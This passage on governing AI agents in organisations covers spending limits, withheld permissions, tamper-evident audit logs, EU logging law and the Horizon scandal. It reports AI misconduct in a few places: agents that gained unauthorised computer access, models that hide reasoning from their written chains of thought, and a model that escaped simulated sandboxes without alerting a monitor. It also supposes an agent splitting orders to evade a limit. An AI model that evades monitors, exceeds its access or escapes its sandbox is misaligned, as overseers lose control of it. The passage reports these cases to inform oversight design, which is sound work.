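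Money limits are easy to enforce, but a cheap purchase can still be sensitive. Under Canadian procurement rules, the Treasury Board Secretariat can require any purchase to go to the Treasury Board, whatever its price. An assistant deputy minister with authority from the minister may also decide whether to use a special higher limit (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2025). A residents' association could similarly let each board member bring a purchase to the next meeting.

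A limit for software also has to take account of speed. Suppose an agent may place orders of up to $400, and the secretary reviews them once a week. If a fault makes it place five orders a day, the association could spend

$400 × 5 × 7 = $14,000

before anyone looks. A person would probably get suspicious on the second day. The agent therefore needs a weekly limit as well, set at what the association could afford to lose between reviews.

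### Instructions and permissions

An organisation can restrict an agent by telling it not to do something or by withholding the access it would need to do it. An agent told never to email owners may misread the instruction, lose track of it during a long task, or follow a contrary instruction hidden in a document. Without access to outgoing email, it cannot email them even if one of these failures occurs.

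The wealth manager Arca withholds certain permissions from its agents. *The agent can prepare the decision without owning it (Arca)* (Neely, 2026) relays an account by Arca's Aman Singh. The agents can spend up to ten days on a client's affairs, for example finding out where the client's money is and preparing a plan to pay a tax bill. They cannot move money, sell assets or write to the client. Fixed rules enforce these restrictions, so they don't depend on the agent's judgement. A person reviews the plan, changes it if necessary and carries it out.

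This is the company's own description, and Neely points out that nobody has verified how well the system performs. Neely also thinks an adviser who receives a finished plan may be signing it rather than making a decision. An agent won't flag a problem it fails to detect. Arca's restrictions can stop the agent from carrying out a bad plan, but they don't help the adviser recognise one. The company could separately test whether problems reach the adviser by planting one in a client's file.

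Governments also recommend withholding permissions from agents. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* advises departments to let agents only read and draft by default, and to grant permission to send, update or publish only for the step that needs it. It also advises having a person confirm any action that changes a record or spends money, unless its effect is demonstrably small and anyone can easily undo it. According to Digital Policy Alert, six cybersecurity agencies went further in May 2026, recommending agents only for defined, low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

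Withholding a permission can fail if another permission has the same effect. The Canadian guide gives the hypothetical example of an agent that drafts replies to requests for help. The agent has no permission to close requests, but the ticketing system can close them automatically after certain replies. During a busy period, the agent triggers several closures this way. Because the team has prepared for this, the system pauses the agent, and employees reopen the requests.

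The association could make a similar mistake. An agent that can't send payments but can edit the list of approved bank accounts could still direct the roofer's money to a thief. Before relying on a restriction, the board should have somebody try to get the agent to break it.

Instructions are still necessary for matters of judgement, because no permission setting can express "prefer a roofer who will answer the phone in ten years". The board should use instructions to guide how the agent does its work, and permissions to block what it must never do.

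### The association's table

The following table combines the methods for the roof project, using invented names. Shah is the president, Cole the treasurer, Mendes the secretary and Adeyemi another board member. Novak chairs the panel on fines and has no part in issuing them.

| Decision | Who is responsible | Limit | When to escalate | What the software cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the charge | Each owner decides, and Mendes runs the vote | $1,500 per home | A higher charge needs a new vote | Submit a ballot |
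| Choice of roofer | The board decides, after Adeyemi has read every bid | $180,000 in total | A more expensive choice goes back to the owners | Accept or reject a bid |
| Contract | Shah signs | The price and terms the board approved | Any other term goes to the board | Use Shah's signature |
| Extra work | Shah | $2,000 in total for the project | Larger amounts go to the board, and to the owners if they need a new charge | Agree to a change in the contract |
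| Instalments | Cole confirms that each one is due | The amount in the contract for that stage | If the account is new or has changed, Cole phones the roofer and Adeyemi releases the payment | Add or edit a bank account |
| Disputed late fine | Novak and two other owners | $75 | If a panel member helped to issue the fine, Mendes finds a replacement | Reject an objection |

The software can still prepare and carry out much of this work. If the roofer claims $6,000 for extra timber, the software can check the claim against the contract, but it has to send it to the board because the amount exceeds Shah's limit.

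The table names people as well as offices because software can keep running after the person responsible for it has left. The Canadian guide recommends naming a deputy for absences, and pausing an agent when its owner leaves unless somebody else has taken over. If Cole resigned halfway through the project, the instalments would stop until the board appointed a new treasurer. The delay might annoy the roofer, but it is better than having nobody responsible for $60,000 payments.

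### What erodes the line

Automation can make a human decision look slow even if the decision takes no longer than before. If a manager needs ten days to prepare a purchase and the board takes two days to approve it, the board accounts for 17% of the total time. Once software cuts the preparation to one day, the board's share rises to 67%, and people will start to ask why the board is holding everything up.

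Automation targets can add to this pressure. In *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?*, Mills (2026) interviewed Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company, Taktile, sells decision software to banks and insurers. Wehmeyer warns that a business can raise its automation rate and still do worse, because the software may be approving bad loans or paying claims it shouldn't. Managers should therefore also track approval rates and how often people correct the software.

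Competition makes a careful process harder to keep. If one lender approves loans in a minute and another takes a day so that a person can review them, borrowers who qualify with both may choose the faster one. The slower lender is then left with a larger share of applicants the faster one refused. It may drop the human review even if its managers think it is worthwhile. A law requiring human review at both lenders removes this pressure, but one lender's own policy cannot.

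People may end up reviewing very little of the work that agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, estimates that staff at leading AI companies review less than 0.01% of what agents do inside those companies. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, roughly one or two in every thousand, and people review about 50. That implies 50 to 100 million records a week, of which people review at most 0.0001%. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

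A low rate doesn't prove that the companies are careless, since software screens the records first and most are presumably harmless. But if people see so little of the routine work, it matters more which decisions they keep. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies disclose:

- which major decisions they reserve for people, such as whether to release a model
- how often people reject flawed proposals that testers have planted
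- any case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway.

According to the report, Anthropic is considering human approval for certain decisions but has not said which. Publishing the list would let outsiders notice if it got shorter. The association could do the same by sending its table to every owner.

People can also get round a limit by splitting one decision into several smaller ones. If the treasurer may approve up to $2,000, a manager can divide a $5,700 gutter repair into three orders of $1,900. An agent might do this without intending to evade the rule, because a single order failed and smaller ones went through. The association should add up everything it buys for the same project, and everything it buys from the same supplier within a year, before comparing the totals with the limit.

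Splitting is harder to spot when no money is involved. Software might first remove roofers who answered late, then those with few reviews, and finally those above a certain price. Each step looks like clerical work, but the board ends up with one bid to approve. The Canadian directive covers this because it applies to software that makes any decision leading to the final one, even if an official makes the final one. Adeyemi's duty to read every bid, in the association's table, has the same purpose.

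### Exceptions and changes

Any fixed limit will sometimes be wrong, so an organisation needs a way to make exceptions. A Canadian department that can't meet part of the directive must explain why. The assistant deputy minister responsible for the project and the department's chief information officer both have to approve the request. It then goes to a government-wide review board, so the people who want the exception can't grant it to themselves.

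The association needs a faster way to approve emergency purchases. Suppose a storm tears off part of the new roof on a Sunday, and a temporary cover costs $3,500. This is above Shah's limit, but waiting for a board meeting could ruin several homes. The board could let any two of its members approve in writing one emergency purchase of up to $5,000, and require them to report it at the next meeting. The approval should cover only that purchase. If the board keeps granting the same exception, it should change the limit openly.

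Wehmeyer recommends testing any change to an automated process on past decisions, then having a person approve it and keeping a way to reverse it. For example, if the manager proposed letting software pay familiar suppliers up to $1,000 instead of $300, the board could run last year's invoices through the new rule. The test might show that the rule would have saved a volunteer 14 five-minute reviews, or 70 minutes, but paid one $900 invoice twice, leaving the association to recover $900. The board would then probably keep the old limit, or add a check for duplicates and test the rule again.

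Goldberg recommends reviewing an AI policy every six months if the organisation is actively using AI, and every year if it isn't. The Canadian guide calls for a new assessment whenever an agent gets different tools, data or permissions. The association should also reassess the agent when its supplier replaces the underlying model, because the old test results may no longer apply.

It should be easier to tighten the limits in the table than to loosen them. Any board member should be able to pause the software immediately, but only the full board should be able to raise a limit or give an agent a new permission. Even the full board should not be able to let software vote on the owners' behalf, because that power does not belong to the board.

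## Audit trails and what they can prove

The association's table sets out who may decide what, but the owners need a record of what the software and the officers did to tell whether anyone followed it. Accountants call such a record a detective control because it helps people find mistakes after they happen, while an approval is a preventive control, meant to stop mistakes from happening. Reviewing records afterwards usually takes less work than approving everything in advance, since people can read a sample when it suits them. But this review can replace prior approval only if the record is reliable and finding a mistake later still does some good.

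### What to record

Here is a record of the roofer's $60,000 deposit, assuming that the roofer really had changed banks.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | The association's payment agent prepared the transfer, Cole confirmed the account and Adeyemi released the money |
| Authority | The roofing contract and the board's table of limits, as adopted on 2 February |
| Inputs | Copies of the invoice, the signed contract and the list of approved accounts |
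| System version | The model's name and version, its instructions, tools and permissions |
| Proposal | Hold the payment, because the account number differs from the one in the contract |
| Human changes | Cole phoned the roofer on the number in the contract, recorded the new account and lifted the hold |
| Reasons | The deposit is due, and the roofer confirmed the change by phone |
| Outcome | The bank sent $60,000, with its reference number |
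| Time | 3 March: invoice 09:12, hold 09:13, phone call 14:05, release 16:40 |

The software's proposal and the officers' changes need separate entries. If Cole's correction overwrote the proposal, nobody could later count how often the software was wrong or how often people corrected it. The association should keep copies of documents instead of links, because a shared file may change. The recorded times can also be good evidence of rubber-stamping, as they would have been if Adeyemi had opened the file three seconds before releasing the money.

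Companies often cite an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. The article recommends better evidence: a named reviewer, what that person may decide, what triggers a review, where a problem goes next and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

### Making alterations visible

Anyone who can edit a log can hide a theft in it. A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short code, and even a tiny change to the record produces a completely different code. In a hash chain, each new code also depends on the one before:

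h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ r_i),

where r_i is the new record, h_(i−1) is the previous code, ‖ means joining the two end to end, and H is the hash function.

A reader can work out a toy version by hand. The code starts at 0. Each payment's code is the remainder after multiplying the previous code by 17, adding the amount in dollars and dividing by 997. Suppose somebody steals $3,000 from the account and changes the roofer's deposit in the log from $60,000 to $63,000 so that the log matches the bank balance.

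| Entry | Original amount | Original code | Altered amount | Recalculated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Electricity | $300 | 300 | $300 | 300 |
| 2. Roofer's deposit | $60,000 | 295 | $63,000 | 304 |
| 3. Ladder | $152 | 182 | $152 | 335 |

If the thief changes only the amount, anyone who recalculates the second code gets 304 but finds 295 in the log. If the thief also changes the second code, the third no longer fits. This toy function is easy to cheat, because a deposit of $60,997 would also produce 295. Real systems use much stronger functions, such as SHA-256.

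A careful thief would recalculate every later code. The log would then end in 335 and be consistent, so nothing in it would reveal the change. The association therefore has to give the latest code to an outsider, such as its accountant. If the accountant has 182 on file, a log with 335 at the same entry is a forgery. The accountant would also notice if somebody deleted the last few entries, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. The company Surety has published such codes in the *New York Times* since 1995, so a forger would have to alter every library's copy of the newspaper. Entries made since the last code went out are unprotected, so an association that sends one every Friday leaves up to a week of entries exposed.

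A long chain is awkward when someone wants to check one entry. An owner who disputes a fine would need every later record to recalculate the chain, including her neighbours' payments. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by hashing records in pairs, then pairs of the results, until one code remains, called the root. With four records whose codes are a, b, c and d,

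root = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d)).

To prove that the third record is in the log, the association gives the owner the record along with d and H(a ‖ b). She calculates c from the record, uses the two codes to calculate the root, and compares it with the accountant's copy, without seeing the other three records. Doubling the size of the log adds only one code to the proof. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a week produces 520,000 records a year, and proving that any one of them is in the log takes 19 codes. Web browsers already rely on public logs built this way to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

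Neither method can reveal a payment that nobody recorded. The system that releases the money should write the log, so that the agent cannot pay without leaving an entry, and the agent should have no way to edit the log. An owner should still compare the entries with the bank statement. Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter describe in *Lawfare* (Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*) how OpenAI's internal agents gained unauthorised access to computers belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

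### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it once it is on the market, and monitor how it operates in use. For most systems the Act goes no further, but for remote biometric identification the log must also show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result.

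Article 19, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the companies that supply these systems to keep the logs for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of the organisations that use them. Both duties cover only logs that the supplier or user controls, so a company that rents an agent should make sure its contract gives it access to the logs. Other laws can change the period, and financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

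Six months is short, since a person may need longer to discover a wrong decision and find a lawyer. Under Robodebt, the Australian government asked people for payslips from years before. The Act also doesn't prescribe a format. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that ordinary logging captures what an agent did, but that a company may struggle to prove to a regulator that nobody has modified the log since.

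Under the SEC's Rule 17a-4, US securities brokers must keep many records for three or six years. Since 2023, they have been able to store electronic records either in a format that nobody can rewrite or erase, or with a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion, including who made it, from which they can re-create the original. The rule predates AI agents, but it is a better model for their logs than the AI Act's three broad purposes for logging.

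Han notes that SR 26-2, US regulators' 2026 guidance on the risks of banks' models, does not cover generative or agentic AI. The AI Act would not require the residents' association to log its invoice payments even if it were in Europe, because paying invoices is not among the Act's high-risk uses.

### Whose agent was it?

The first field in the record is hard to fill in if the agent uses somebody's password. If it uses Cole's, the bank's log will show that Cole logged in, whether it was Cole, the agent or a thief.

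*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy that extends the standards behind "sign in with" buttons on websites. An agent would present three digital credentials. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and the third shows that the user delegated a particular task to the agent, within stated limits. A supplier could check all three before accepting an order and log them afterwards. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper on the same problem, asking, among other things, how agents could keep tamper-proof logs and how to trace each action back to a person's authorisation.

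AP2's signed mandates do part of this job for purchases. But none of these credentials can prove that the agent understood the task, and a thief who takes over Cole's account could issue a valid credential.

### The Verifiability Gap

Even a complete log may not let anyone reconstruct how a model reached its decision. Han calls the shortfall the Verifiability Gap:

gap = max(0, verification required − verification available).

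The first quantity rises with the software's authority. The second depends on whether the lender can explain the decision faithfully and reproduce it.

Han tested whether a past decision could be reproduced, using a simple credit model that was then retrained on more data without changing the rules. The two versions were almost equally accurate on 1,937 applications not used in training, but they gave different results for 23 of them. One applicant scored 0.5580 under the old version, just above the 0.55 cut-off for refusal, but 0.5488 under the new one, which would have led to a referral instead. A lender that had kept only the new version could not show why it had refused the applicant.

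Lenders that rent a model have less control over this, because the supplier decides when to change the model. Han tested four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus, spanning 185 days, on 32 invented financial cases. The first two releases usually gave the same answers, but from the third onwards about 9% of answers differed from the original ones, always in the more cautious direction. The newest release also rejected a randomness-reducing setting that an auditor might need to repeat an old decision.

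Repeatable answers are not necessarily good ones. With randomness switched off, a small model produced identical records every time it processed the same 32 real credit applications. It approved all 32, including 12 that the earlier credit model had refused.

Han also derives a minimum for how much a lender must keep:

H(B) ≥ H(T | Y).

H measures information in bits and is not the hash function above. B is the retained evidence, T is the process and Y is the outcome. If a refusal could have come about in eight equally likely ways, the lender needs at least log₂ 8 = 3 bits of evidence to tell which one occurred. Those bits must help distinguish between the eight ways, so a larger log is not always more useful.

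Han wants lenders to preserve the model itself where they can, along with its settings, the exact data its tools returned, the messages between agents and the approval thresholds. If a supplier won't release its model, the lender should delegate less or run its own model. Han also wants lenders to reauthorise an agent whenever its model or arrangement changes.

This standard is demanding, and people don't meet it either. A bank can't rerun a loan officer's decision from last March, although it can question the officer. Some decisions don't need rerunning. The owners can check the roofer's deposit by comparing the invoice, the contract and the bank account, however the software reached its proposal. Rerunning matters more when the decision rests on the model's assessment, such as a prediction that an applicant will not repay.

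### Reasons that may not be the real ones

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that text may leave out what actually determined the answer, so it is not a reliable record of why a decision was made. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by adding hints to questions and looking at cases where a model had used the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

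Both models are now old, but the problem remains. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported on 2 December 2026 that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

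Models have needed to write down their working to solve hard problems. But *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. A payment agent could therefore make a fairly complicated decision without leaving a written record of its reasoning.

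Recent models were also better at omitting a subject from their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they had trouble doing so consistently over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) likewise predicts that written reasoning will become a weaker guide as models become more intelligent.

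A log of actions avoids that problem, but a monitor reading it can still miss harmful behavior. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a program can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. An auditor with a week to study the same log might have caught more of the others, but only after the model had escaped.

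An organisation should therefore label a model's reasons as the model's own account and test them where it can. Han tested the preserved credit model's reasons by changing one fact about the refused applicant at a time. Each of three changes turned the refusal into a referral, as the stated reasons had implied. Such a test gives much stronger evidence than the written explanation alone, but it requires the version of the model that made the decision.

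### Horizon

One of the worst recent cases of misplaced trust in computer records involved ordinary accounting software. In 1999 the UK's Post Office began introducing Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu, in branches run by self-employed sub-postmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people of crimes such as theft and false accounting in cases involving Horizon evidence. The Post Office had prosecuted about 700 of them.

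Many of the losses never happened. In 2015 a worker at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording £8,000 in cash when the screen froze, and she pressed Enter several times. Horizon recorded the cash four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

In December 2019 the High Court in London found that Horizon's faults could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could add transactions to a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in May 2024. A public inquiry reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

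A hash chain would have preserved the four Dalmellington entries without exposing them, because they were false from the start and nobody had altered them later. A transaction that Fujitsu added would have been the next entry in the chain, and only an honest record of who made it would have exposed it. Evidence from outside Horizon could have helped, such as proof that only one £8,000 delivery had taken place. Rivest and Wack's test for voting software relies on the same kind of evidence.

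Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produces evidence that it wasn't. Sub-postmasters could rarely produce any, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the information about Horizon's faults, and the Post Office failed to disclose it to many of the people it prosecuted. An organisation that relies on an agent's log against a customer or employee should have to disclose the system's known faults.

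### Check before or check afterwards?

A later check can replace a human decision beforehand if four things are true:

- People can undo the harm.
- They will find the error while they can still undo it.
- Somebody actually reads the log.
- Somebody will compensate for whatever nobody can undo.

The organisation must also have the right to delegate the decision. If software voted on behalf of the 120 owners, a perfect log would only prove that the owners had not cast the votes themselves.

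The earlier calculation for purchases shows how much the first condition matters. If a mistake meant losing the money for good, approval was worthwhile above $50. Now suppose that a later check finds every mistake and recovers 80% of the money. Approval then saves only the remaining 20%, and the threshold rises to

$50 / 0.2 = $250.

The second condition depends on deadlines. The association can return cleaning supplies for 30 days, so a volunteer who reads the log every three months will find many mistaken orders too late. Reading it every fortnight leaves at least two weeks to send the goods back. A mistake that harms a person may have to be corrected much sooner, since someone whose benefits stop on Monday may be unable to pay the rent on Friday.

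Reading a sample works well for repeated faults and badly for rare ones. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and somebody reads 300 of them at random. If 1% of the actions are wrong, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If the only error is a single theft, the chance of seeing it is 3%. The reader should therefore look at every large or unusual payment and sample the rest. Even then, the experiments on reviewers suggest that the reader will often see an error without recognising it.

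Compensation works only if someone is willing to pay and money can repair the harm. The association can refund a $75 fine with an apology. It can't count on the agent's supplier to replace a stolen deposit, because the supplier's terms may exclude the loss. No payment could restore a year that a wrongly convicted sub-postmaster spent in prison.

| Decision | Can people undo it? | Will they find the error in time? | Who reads the log? | Who compensates? | When to check |
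|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual $300 electricity bill | Yes, the company can credit the next bill | Yes, from the monthly statement | The owner who reconciles the account | The company or the association | Afterwards |
| $400 order of cleaning supplies | Yes, for 30 days | Yes, if someone reads the log every fortnight | The secretary | The association | Afterwards |
| $60,000 to a new bank account | Rarely | Often not, because thieves move money quickly | The treasurer | Perhaps nobody | Before |
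| Ending someone's disability benefits | Only the money, through back pay | Often not before the rent is due | The agency, or a court if the person appeals | The state, for part of the harm | Before |

An organisation can change some of these answers. If the cleaning company accepted returns for only three days, the association could ask for 30, or have the secretary approve each order. The association can also let the software place orders only if someone keeps checking the log. If the secretary hasn't read it for two weeks, the software should stop ordering until somebody has.
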